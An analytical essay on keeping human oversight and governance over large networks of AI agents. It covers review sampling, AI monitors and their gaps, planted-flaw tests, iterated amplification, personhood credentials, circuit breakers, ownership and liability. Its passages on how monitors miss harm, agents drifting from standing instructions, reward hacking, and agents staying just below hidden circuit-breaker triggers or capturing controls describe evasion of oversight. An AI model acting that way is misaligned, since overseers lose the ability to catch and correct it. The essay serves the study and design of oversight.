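Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a site like Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) gathered 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from its first 12 days. Wang and colleagues describe agents that invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation, and began to design a language that people would find hard to read. They chose these cases because they were interesting, and do not say how common such behaviour was. Moltbook was also not isolated from human influence.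 *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that people cannot post there directly but act through their AI assistants, so a person may have prompted any of these posts, perhaps as a joke.

A larger simulation suggests that drift may be a smaller problem than agents failing to express their assigned values to begin with. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave some 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real people from the World Values Survey and had them hold about 4,000 conversations on topics such as the retirement age. Only 2 to 7 per cent of the agents drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half had not expressed their assigned values at the start. Agents with moderate values tended to become more traditional and more concerned with security.

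The test used assigned personalities, so it is not evidence about whether safety training lasts. It matters more for plans in which agents speak for absent people, as Rosenberg's Pluribus Agent would, or vote alongside people, as in Kaplan's network. If Atif and colleagues' result holds for newer models, many such agents would misrepresent people from the start, and a monitor that checked only for change would miss the problem.

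Single agents can also abandon values that people give them while they run. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models that wrote software under standing instructions. The agents broke those instructions more often as time went on when something in their surroundings appealed to a competing value such as security or privacy. If a network passed on the public's latest values as instructions, anyone with a good argument might therefore be able to persuade its agents to abandon them.

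Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies for closed societies. People could review a sample of the agents' output, or designers could regularly add new material from outside. The system could also compare itself with its original model and return to an earlier version if it had moved too far. Like judging by original wants, rolling back would erase changes that people had good reason to make. Fresh human judgments avoid this problem, but they correct the agents only to the extent that the people giving them haven't already taken their views from the agents.

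## Keeping people in the loop at every level

People can use new judgments to correct a network only at human checkpoints, where someone can see, change or stop what happens next. Rosenberg's promise of human values "at every level" could refer to several kinds of checkpoint, and people would do very different work at each.

### What people could see and change

Suppose the hospital that debated moving its clinics now leaves its scheduling to a network of AI agents.

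| Level | What a person would see | What they could change | How long they would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | A letter that moves one patient's appointment | The letter | Seconds or minutes, and only if the agent waits for approval |
| A task | A draft of next month's dialysis rota | The draft, the instructions, or which agent does the work | Hours or days |
| A group of agents | Totals across all clinics, such as how many patients now have late appointments | How many agents run, what they share and how they compete | Days or weeks if harm builds slowly, minutes if it doesn't |
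| The network's goals | How much weight short waits get against easy journeys | That weight | Weeks or months, until the next vote or review |
| The network's rules | Who votes, what counts as harmful, and which decisions only people may take | The rules | Months before launch, and afterwards as long as the amendment procedure allows |

A checkpoint at one level can't replace a checkpoint at another. Each of 200 agents might move a few patients to half past five because that slot is usually empty. Someone who read a single letter or rota would find nothing wrong, but together the agents would fill the slot, and those patients would miss the last bus.

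*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from single agents. It cites experiments in which competing agents divided up a market without being told to, and others in which a population of agents developed a strong bias that no member had individually. It suggests auditing groups as well as individual agents. The remedies for group problems also differ. If agents in a prediction market copy whoever moves first, correcting one agent achieves little, but the platform could delay publishing the overall position. The paper is a research agenda, and Lee and colleagues believe no existing system is yet a full society of agents, so they cannot estimate how common such problems would be.

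People have more time at the higher levels because fewer decisions arise there. They also know less about whom each decision will affect.

### How much people can see

Suppose 30,000 agents each take one consequential action a minute, and 1,000 people each review one randomly chosen action a minute. People then see 3.3 per cent of all actions. If a harmful plan consists of five actions, the chance that someone sees at least one of them is

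1 − (1 − 1/30)⁵ = 0.156,

or about 16 per cent. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, the chance of catching the plan is about 8 per cent. Even this requires a large staff. To keep 1,000 reviewers at work day and night, the network would have to employ about 4,200 people on 40-hour weeks.

The calculation assumes that reviewers pick each action independently and that one action is enough to reveal the plan. If they have to see two of the five actions to recognise the plan, their chance of catching it falls to 1 per cent. If reviewers spent the same effort on whole tasks, they would come across a given plan only 3.3 per cent of the time, but they would see all five actions together. Reviewing single actions is therefore better for catching an obviously harmful act, while reviewing whole tasks is better for catching harm whose parts look innocent, like the three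 sensible rules that together took the school bus away from the outlying estates.

Random sampling also treats every action as equally risky. Suppose software can pick out the riskiest tenth of actions, 3,000 a minute, and 900 of the 1,000 reviewers work on those, seeing 30 per cent of them. If all five actions in the plan are in the risky group, the chance that someone sees at least one rises to 83 per cent. The chance is 31 per cent if only one action is in that group and 2 per cent if none are, which is far worse than under random sampling. Escalation by risk works well against dangers that somebody has anticipated, but it makes other dangers harder to find. A network should therefore keep some reviewers on random samples, if only to learn what the software misses.

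The figure of 30,000 agents comes from Anthropic, which reported about that many doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitoring systems and so has an interest in their call for more outside assessment. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. People review about 50 a week, which is at most 0.0001 per cent of the total, compared with 3.3 per cent in the example. From OpenAI's reports, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' work goes to people for review.

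These figures cover dedicated safety review and leave out the employees who direct agents and read their results as part of their jobs. Anthropic also reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that people are still involved. But people may be much less involved in some parts of the work than in others. On a scale of automation from 0 to 5, Anthropic puts 26 per cent of its AI research and development at the level where AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such averages could hide entire lines of research in which AI leads every task. A network could likewise have plenty of human involvement overall but almost none in some branches.

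### Whether reviewers exercise judgment

A human checkpoint can fail because a person who sees a harmful action may still approve it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Another is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests more readily after approving many.

In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. This is worrying for any network whose agents prepare the choices that people vote on. Some people would presumably have picked the same option without an agent, but Pistillo and colleagues give no figure for people who chose without one. They also quote an AI developer admitting that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

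Berger's participants and the doctors in the NOHARM trial made the opposite mistake and often ignored good advice. One plausible explanation for the difference is that people defend an opinion they already hold but accept a proposal when they have no opinion of their own. A reviewer who opens an agent's finished rota has not yet formed an opinion. The hospital could ask her to note which patients need early appointments before it shows her the draft, although this would take much longer than clicking "approve".

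A network can't detect rubber-stamping from reviewers' overall accuracy. A reviewer who handles one request a minute for seven hours sees 420 a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every 24 working days, and she could approve everything and still be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. American airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds. If the hospital planted a flaw in one request in 100, the reviewer would see about four a day, enough to measure her attention and perhaps to sustain it. Such tests probably make review look better than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, and the designers can plant only the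 kinds of flaw they have thought of.

Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Reviewers also have to act in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. At one action a minute, an agent could take 150 more actions in that time. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would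 surely speed up in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough.

### A tree of people and assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, the fullest theory of human judgment at every level. People direct the work by deciding how to split each question and how to combine the answers, and they never review finished work.

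1. A person receives a question that is too hard for her alone, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better.
2. She splits it into smaller questions. Which design would be more useful? Which would cost less? What could go wrong with each? Copies of an AI assistant answer them.
3. She combines the answers. This requires value judgments, for instance about how much risk the city should accept.
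4. A second program learns to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, so that she doesn't have to do it every time.
5. That program and copies of the assistant answer many more questions together. Developers train the assistant to give the same answers directly, without splitting anything.
6. The improved assistant replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

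At first the assistant answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. The assistant then learns to give the simple answers she can give alone. With its help, she can answer slightly harder questions, and the assistant learns to answer those too. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, because the standard is implicit in how she combines the assistant's simpler answers.

Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. Each question therefore leads to a tree of people who consult one another's assistants. If everyone asks three smaller questions and the tree has five levels, it contains 121 people. In principle, human judgment shapes every step of an answer that no single person could have produced.

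None of these people would be part of the trained system. The second program imitates the person's decisions, and developers discard the tree after training, so the assistant may reach its answers in an entirely different way. Her values enter during training, so unless she keeps splitting questions afterwards, this is closer to fixing values in advance than to continuous value integration. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person, helped by the current model, also inspects that model whenever its training target changes. This adds checkpoints, but they also happen during training.

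Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. One involved repeatedly shuffling 64 items in the same way. The system splits the question of where an item ends up after 16 shuffles into where eight shuffles would take it and where another eight would take it from there. It learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, more than a person could ever provide, while the new method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, which a person could provide.

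However, no people took part in these experiments. A hand-written algorithm split the questions, and the researchers chose problems they knew how to split. They say the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems.

Some problems may not split usefully. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole, but they reply that splitting needs to help only a little. If ten copies of the assistant do 10 per cent better than one, the assistant still has something better than itself to learn from. But somebody has to ask the right smaller questions. A manager who split "Should we move the clinics?" into cost, space and waiting times would never have received an answer about the last bus. The people lower in the tree would not have noticed the omission, because each would see only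 one small question.

Errors can also compound. Suppose each of the 121 people in the tree is right 99 per cent of the time when the answers from below are right, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The final answer is then right about 30 per cent of the time (0.99¹²¹). If three people answer each question and a majority decides, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 and the final answer is right about 96 per cent of the time, but this takes three times as much work. The calculation also assumes independent errors, and copies of one assistant are likely to make the same mistakes. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, because each answer depended on several right answers from the level below.

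### How much communication agreement takes

The members of a real network disagree, unlike those of an ideal tree, who are all copies of one person. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how much people and AI agents would have to communicate before they agreed on what matters. Nayebi introduced the framework in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and gave revised results in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

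The model has N agents, who can be people or AIs, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. Agents start with their own information and beliefs about which state is likely, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε (epsilon) with probability greater than 1 − δ (delta).

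Nayebi proves that for some objectives, sets of states and starting beliefs, any method of communication whatever needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means that the requirement grows at least this fast, apart from a constant multiplier. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Suppose there are ten objectives, ε is 0.01, logarithms are to base 2 and the multiplier is one. If a thousand agents share the communication equally, each must send about 8 kilobytes, or about 1,400 words of text. With a million agents, each must send about 8 megabytes, or about 1.4 million words.

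Under the assumptions, agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, never lie and receive every message intact. Nayebi argues that if agreement is difficult even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

He also proves a higher minimum for a narrower class of methods. In these methods, each bit of a message can change agents' probability estimates only by a limited factor, and agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. They need at least Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits, where D is the number of possible states in the smallest task and ν (nu) measures how far apart agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be enormous in a realistic task. The ideal agents can always reach agreement, with at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D now refers to the largest task.

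Nayebi constructs a case in which agents with limited computing power, who have to learn about one another by sampling, need a number of samples that grows as eᴰ, where D is the number of possible states. For 20 states, eᴰ is about 485 million. He concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large systems, because sampling will miss rare states where something goes badly wrong. His proof shows that a certain family of methods can miss such states in the worst case, but not how often a real system would find and exploit them. He also calculates that his own method might take two agents with limited computing power more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with one objective and very loose standards of agreement. A better method might be much faster.

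The general minimum is a worst case, and people who share a language and a culture may start much closer together. It also requires every pair of members to agree, including pairs of AI agents. A thousand members form 499,500 pairs, but if each member only had to agree with one published standard, there would be just a thousand comparisons.

A network can act without its members agreeing. If a million people vote on ten questions, they cast ten million ballots, and nobody has to persuade anybody. Nayebi's results are therefore a serious problem for a network that waits for everyone to agree on every value, but much less of a problem for one that uses an integration rule. That rule would have to settle the conflicts that discussion could not. Nayebi advises aligning AI systems on a small set of objectives that most people can accept and concentrating checks on the situations where failure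 would be most dangerous. Kaplan's millions of participants could follow that advice, but they would have to give up hope of passing on all their values.

### Setting policy and leaving the actions to agents

Designers could have people decide only goals and rules, and accept that people will never see most actions. AI companies still work roughly this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that people set the overall direction of research and make the final decision on steps such as releasing a model, although in one Anthropic project setting the direction was already the only meaningful thing a human did.

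If the hospital network faces ten policy decisions a year, its staff can spend weeks on each, but they give up knowledge of individual cases. Under a policy of avoiding "serious hardship", agents would decide whether a missed bus counts. Staff would also learn about the results mainly from reports that agents had written, and would choose among options that agents had prepared. In the trial with the secretly assigned preferences, people were easy to lead when they made choices this way.

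Patients could supply part of what the policymakers lack. Each patient who receives a letter reviews the one action that affects them, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of actions. Letting patients appeal quickly to a person might therefore find more harm than a thousand inspectors sampling at random. But appeals would miss harm that patients can't see, such as an earlier slot an agent never offered them, and they would come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

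### Letting AI review for people

A network of this size needs AI monitors, which can read everything. Suppose one examines all 30,000 actions a minute and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It would raise about 30 false alarms a minute, so 1,000 reviewers could spend half an hour on each. If it also catches 90 per cent of harmful plans, people will have a chance to stop far more of them than the 16 per cent they would see by sampling.

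The remaining 10 per cent never reach a person, however many reviewers there are. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, especially if both run on similar models. Coverage also has gaps. Anthropic's figures apply to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors most but not all settings. Pistillo and colleagues also report that some agents have run with monitoring switched off.

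People who review only the cases a monitor flags give up control over what reaches them. Somebody has to define harm for the monitor, and that definition is a fixed value until people revise it. If it covers privacy and fraud but not patients stranded without a bus, reviewers will get no flags about those patients and may assume nothing is wrong. Regular random samples, appeals and planted flaws would help people find such omissions, but reviewers would have to spend time on cases the monitor did not flag.

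### Running the network at human speed

The network could also wait for a person to approve each action. With 1,000 reviewers approving one action a minute apiece, each of the 30,000 agents could act once every half hour. People would see every action, but the network would run at a thirtieth of its former speed, and the constant requests would make approval fatigue likely among reviewers.

A compromise is to wait for human approval only before actions that are hard to undo. If these make up 1 per cent of the total, there are 300 a minute, and 1,000 reviewers can spend more than three minutes on each. Software would still have to identify these actions correctly. Steps that can be reversed individually can also become irreversible together, as when a hospital moves patients out of a clinic a few at a time until the clinic has to close.

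Kaplan says his network would stay safe even when people couldn't keep pace, so he would presumably see no need to slow it down for them. If agents spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people, a company that removed every wait could finish the same work up to five times as fast. Each human step that a company automates makes the remaining ones a larger share of the delay, which increases the pressure to remove the next one. A hospital might accept the delay for letters to dialysis patients, since a wrong letter could leave someone without treatment. A company racing to build the next model has more to gain from removing its checkpoints, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do so until no human remains in the loop.

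## Who governs such a network and by what rules

A network's human checkpoints last only as long as nobody with the power to remove them chooses to do so. Asking the members who should hold that power doesn't settle the matter, because somebody must already have decided who the members are and what their answer can change. At least seven questions need an answer:

1. Who is a member?
2. How much does each voice count?
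3. Which rules can members change, and by what majority?
4. Who can halt the network?
5. Who audits it?
6. Who owns it?
7. Who is liable when it does harm?

Kaplan's promise of a vote for every participant means little until someone has answered the rest.

### Real people, duplicates and fakes

Suppose the hospital network asks 1,000 patients whether to close a clinic, and they vote 550 to 450 to keep it open. Someone who favours closure could overturn that ten-point lead by adding 101 fake accounts, about 9 per cent of the new total, so that closure wins by 551 votes to 550.

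Bridging rules, which favour proposals that opposed groups both accept, make it even easier to block a proposal. For example, a proposal that 90 per cent of a group of 700 and 85 per cent of a group of 300 approve scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which would have passed the 0.723 threshold in the collective constitution study. Eighteen fake accounts voting no in the smaller group would lower the score to 0.722 and block it. To get into that group, each fake account would have to vote like its members on everything else, which is tedious for a person but easy for an AI agent.

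The US Federal Communications Commission received millions of fake comments when it consulted the public on net neutrality in 2017. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that the methods used were far cruder than what AI now allows. AI accounts are becoming harder to tell from people and cheaper to run. Many such accounts, each with its own history, writing style and slightly different opinion, could together pass for the public. In Rosenberg's linked rooms, they would add votes, and surrogate agents would also carry their arguments to real people.

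Even without fraud, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of participants. Ruan (2026) reports in *Governance by Design* that more than 770,000 AI agents registered on Moltbook within about a week, but only 12 per cent of them were active during the three weeks that researchers studied.

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

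1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person, for instance by meeting them or examining a physical document. It gives each person at most one credential, which they can keep on their phone.
2. When they join a network, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
3. They receive a pseudonym that stays the same on this network but differs on every other service. Even if the issuer and the services pooled their records, they could not link the pseudonyms.
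4. If they break the rules, the network can suspend them, and they cannot use the same credential to sign up again.

The method relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. It could also be used to link forty agents to one member without identifying that member, so that the agents share a single vote. This would settle a question that Kaplan leaves open.

Credentials would reduce cheating but not end it. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single body controls access. But if the hospital network accepted credentials from five issuers, 26 opponents of the clinic could each collect five and together cast 104 extra votes, enough to close it. A credential also shows only that a person holds the account, and that person might sell their vote or let an agent decide how to cast it.

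Members may keep quiet for fear that someone can trace their views to them, even if nobody can. Readers may dismiss what people without credentials write as disinformation. A hostile government could withhold credentials to silence its critics, and about 850 million people have no official identity document. If voters are anonymous, the network can't tell whether they include enough dialysis patients without asking for more information, and each extra fact makes a person easier to identify.

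The case for anonymity is weaker for agents that act than for people who vote. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose registering every agent under an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's legal identity. A network could keep people's ballots secret and still require every agent to have a named owner.

Once the network knows who its members are, someone still has to decide how much each member's input counts. Besides the combination rules discussed earlier, a network can weight votes by money. Ruan describes MoltDAO, an early experiment in which people and AI agents vote with a digital currency tied to the dollar. Members gain nothing by opening fake accounts, because 1,000 dollars carries the same voting power in one account as it does split across a hundred. But rich members can outvote poor ones. Wealth can also give some members more influence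 between votes. Lee and colleagues warn that agents working for well-resourced users could take most of a scarce resource, such as appointment slots, and suggest that platforms cap what any one user can claim.

### Rules that change easily and rules that don't

Members must be able to change most rules easily so that the network can keep taking in their values. In the hospital network, these rules would include how to weigh short waits against easy journeys and what counts as serious hardship. Operating rules also need changing when they stop working. Lee and colleagues point out that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail when many agents learn to flood the channel before others can speak. A simple majority is enough to change any of these rules, because members can correct a mistake at the next vote.

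The same ease is dangerous when a rule protects people's ability to correct mistakes. Suppose 48 per cent of members want to take the vote away from people who rarely use the clinics, and 1,000 randomly chosen members vote on the proposal every month. It will win by chance about one month in ten. Over a year, it has about a 70 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the people it excludes then can't vote to reverse it. If changing the rule required 55 per cent of the vote, the proposal would almost never pass. If it required a simple majority in two votes six months apart, each attempt would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

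Protected rules should cover who may vote, who can halt the network, what it must publish, which irreversible harms it may never cause, and how the protected rules themselves can be amended. If a decision requires 60 per cent of the vote but 51 per cent of members can change that requirement, then 51 per cent can lower the threshold and pass the decision anyway.

One objection to protecting rules with a supermajority is that it also preserves the founders' mistakes. With a 60 per cent threshold, 41 per cent of members can indefinitely keep a rule that the other 59 per cent reject. Delaying changes is often better protection, because it stops sudden moods and temporary floods of fake accounts from changing the rules but still lets a lasting majority do so. Higher thresholds make more sense for the few changes that would prevent members from changing their minds later.

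### Stopping and auditing the network

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of how to halt a network of agents. They think human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass work to one another. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth divided the work and combined the results. People could also belong to the patchwork. If they did only narrow tasks that the agents assigned, and the agents set the goals, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. People can therefore be part of a network without governing it.

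They propose four layers of defence:

- Market rules. Agents trade in a closed environment with guarded exits to the outside world. They pay for the harm they cause others, and a tamper-proof record stores their decisions.
- Safety standards for each agent. Before entering, an agent must show that it resists attacks and stops on command.
- Monitoring. Software watches for new dangers, such as a tightly connected group of agents whose abilities suddenly improve, and independent human overseers can intervene.
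- Outside regulation. This includes liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one group can gather.

The market rules include circuit breakers, which slow or stop agents automatically. One might trip when agents suddenly trade much faster, or when one group takes most of the computing power. The response could range from a speed limit on a few agents to a pause in all non-essential activity until someone finds the cause. Stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already handed its task to others, so the system must also track delegated work. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers hidden, because agents would learn to stay just below a known limit. But then ordinary members can't check the triggers either, and have to trust whoever sets them.

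People also need a way to stop the network. Suppose three independent overseers would each recognise a real emergency 70 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop the network, it stops in 97 per cent of emergencies. If two must agree, the figure falls to 78 per cent, and if all three must agree, to 34 per cent. But if any one overseer can stop the network, a mistaken or malicious one can stop it needlessly, which could harm patients if a hospital relies on it for scheduling. A reasonable compromise would let any overseer impose a short pause but require a majority to extend it.

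Tomašev and colleagues have not tested this framework, and they say that many of its measures still need development and that its layers must fail for different reasons. Four independent layers that each miss one threat in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. But if a shared weakness makes all four mithe same 2 per cent of threats, the combined system misses at least 2 per cent. Hospitals could start with the kind of trial that *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests for high-risk sectors, running agents first in a sealed environment where they can't affect real patients.

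Auditing raises the problem of scale again, since people can read only a tiny share of what agents do. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a research team at Google, want AI systems to audit one another. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment instead, which relies on norms and roles, with people filling some of the roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court's AI could check whether another branch of government assesses risks lawfully.

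Someone would have to write a protocol for each role. The protocol for the hospital's auditor would specify which records the auditor may see, where it must report, how the scheduling company can appeal and who can dismiss the auditor. The auditor should answer to someone other than the company, and preferably run on a different model from the agents, so that it shares fewer of their blind spots. Real courts have well-defined roles, but they also rely on penalties such as dismissal or prison for a corrupt judge.

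Evans and colleagues offer little evidence that institutional alignment works. Their essay cites their own finding that advanced models argue with themselves while reasoning, and that encouraging this makes them more accurate on hard problems. The finding suggests that using different perspectives helps models solve problems, but it doesn't show that agents in different roles would keep one another honest.

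### Sixteen institutions for a society of agents

Ruan lists the institutions that an internet-wide society of agents would need. The list is based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these jobs into four, which gives sixteen institutions. For each institution, Ruan asks whether it has the infrastructure it needs, whether it operates, whether it coordinates with the others and whether written values guide it.

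Ruan applied these 64 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, and the projects around it, including Moltbook.

| Job | The four institutions, in plain terms | "Yes" answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Investment, quality control, innovation, shared technical standards | 5 |
| Pursue common goals | Administration, day-to-day enforcement of policy, a legislature, a constitution | 3 |
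| Hold members together | Forums for competing interests, citizenship and sanctions, courts, membership criteria | 3 |
| Preserve values | Certification, training for new agents, moral oversight, protection of core values | 1 |

Only 12 of the 64 answers (19 per cent) were yes, and nine of those concerned infrastructure. None of the institutions coordinated with another or worked from written values. For example, the ecosystem could scan software for malware and hide suspicious items, but an owner whose agent was wrongly sanctioned had no court to appeal to. Ruan blames missing institutions for several security failures, including an attack that spread 1,184 malicious add-ons.

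The count depends on judgment. Ruan calls 19 per cent a maximum, but looser scoring in the same paper gives 30 per cent. The legislature also gets no points in the text but one in the table. Two people scored the questions independently and mostly agreed, so the broad pattern is probably sound for what these projects had publicly documented by March 2026.

It is much less certain that a network needs all sixteen institutions. Ruan presents the full set as a design recommendation, and says the case for it would be weaker if a network stayed cooperative and aligned with fewer than eight. Nobody has shown that adding a missing institution makes agents safer. Parsons also assumed that societies tend to hold together, whereas some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around. The scheme is most useful as a checklist. Kaplan could use it to specify where a member of his network would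 appeal a decision, or who would train a new agent before it began work.

### An owner who can overrule the members

In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook. Ruan sees this as a warning, because a profit-making company now controls the main place where these agents interact and develop norms. A similar sale could put a new owner in charge of any network, including one whose members had voted on its rules. Even without a sale, an owner can switch off the servers, replace the model or change the terms of use.

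*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out Democracy Levels, from 0 to 5, that describe how much power an owner has given up. The table applies them to Kaplan's proposed vote on his network's ethics.

| Level | What the vote would do on Kaplan's network |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no vote, and the company decides alone |
| 1 | Members advise the company, which interprets their views as it likes |
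| 2 | Members produce a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The company cannot veto the members' rule if it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| 4 | Binding votes start automatically, for instance before every major update |
| 5 | Members also decide when and how to hold votes, under a system of checks and balances |

Without an enforceable commitment, Kaplan's proposal is only at level 1, although the promised vote sounds like level 3 or higher. Kaplan doesn't explain how the vote would bind the company, and the company designs the methods for settling conflicts between values. To reach level 3, Kaplan would have to state which subjects the vote covers, who decides whether a rule is feasible, and what members can do if the company ignores them.

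A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether voters are representative and well informed, whether the process resists manipulation, and whether outsiders can hold the owner to its commitments. If 101 fake accounts can close a clinic, a binding vote is worse than an advisory one. A process can also have power without being representative, or be representative without having much power. Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts reach level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The collective constitution experiment drew on a roughly representative group of Americans and reached only level 1, although Anthropic later used one of its clauses to train a released model. The framework helps people test vague claims of democracy, but it contains no evidence that networks at higher levels make safer decisions.

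Changing who owns the network could make a promise harder to break. The Collective Intelligence Project wants to offer founders alternatives to the usual start-up, including cooperatives, companies that cap investors' returns, and perpetual purpose trusts, which hold an organisation for a stated purpose. It also suggests letting people elect board members. Members control a cooperative, but they might vote to sell it. Trustees can't sell for their own profit, but they decide what the trust's purpose means. A cap on returns reduces what an owner can gain by overruling members, but the owner can still overrule them. If Kaplan's company is granted the patents it has applied for, it could also keep some control over a network it didn't own by setting the licence terms.

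Software can only partly constrain a network's owner. A smart contract could apply the result of a vote automatically, but only while somebody keeps the computers it depends on running. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture central controls such as the registry of identities or the circuit breakers and use them against everyone else.

### Who is liable, and what the law covers

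An agent that harms a patient can't pay compensation, and a dozen other agents may have contributed to its plan. Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a model, because courts can hold a firm liable without working out which employee caused the harm. Lawmakers could treat a group of agents similarly, provided they could identify its owners.

Owners could also deposit a bond before their agents took on risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Suppose an owner gains 10,000 tokens each time an agent skips a safety check, keeps the gain either way, and gets caught one time in five. The bond would have to exceed 50,000 tokens to make cheating unprofitable. A small clinic might not be able to afford that, while a rich owner could deposit it for a badly trained agent, a problem Ruan also notes. Insurance would spread the cost, and insurers could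 refuse to cover unsafe agents, but at first they would have no past claims on which to base their prices.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

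The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but has no category for a network of agents. If one company sold the hospital a complete scheduling network, regulators could treat it as a single system, although moving routine appointments would probably not count as high-risk. On Kaplan's network, members would bring agents customised by many different people, so it is unclear who would count as the provider of the whole network. Even if every agent complied with the law, their combined actions might cause harm.

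Ruan compares the Act with four other frameworks, including Singapore's guidance on AI agents and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed person in charge. Ruan concludes that a network could follow all five frameworks and still have nothing to coordinate its institutions. That conclusion depends on the sixteen-part scheme, but the gap in responsibility exists even if the scheme is wrong.

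### When institutions stop needing people

Laws, votes and audits protect people only if those in power have some reason to respect them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of this reason comes from the powerful needing other people, and that AI could remove that need without a sudden takeover.

1. People influence economies and states on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
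2. Economies and states also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order.
3. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
4. People's deliberate influence then weakens too. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
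5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments get their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. An AI-run state might still hold elections, but officials would rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

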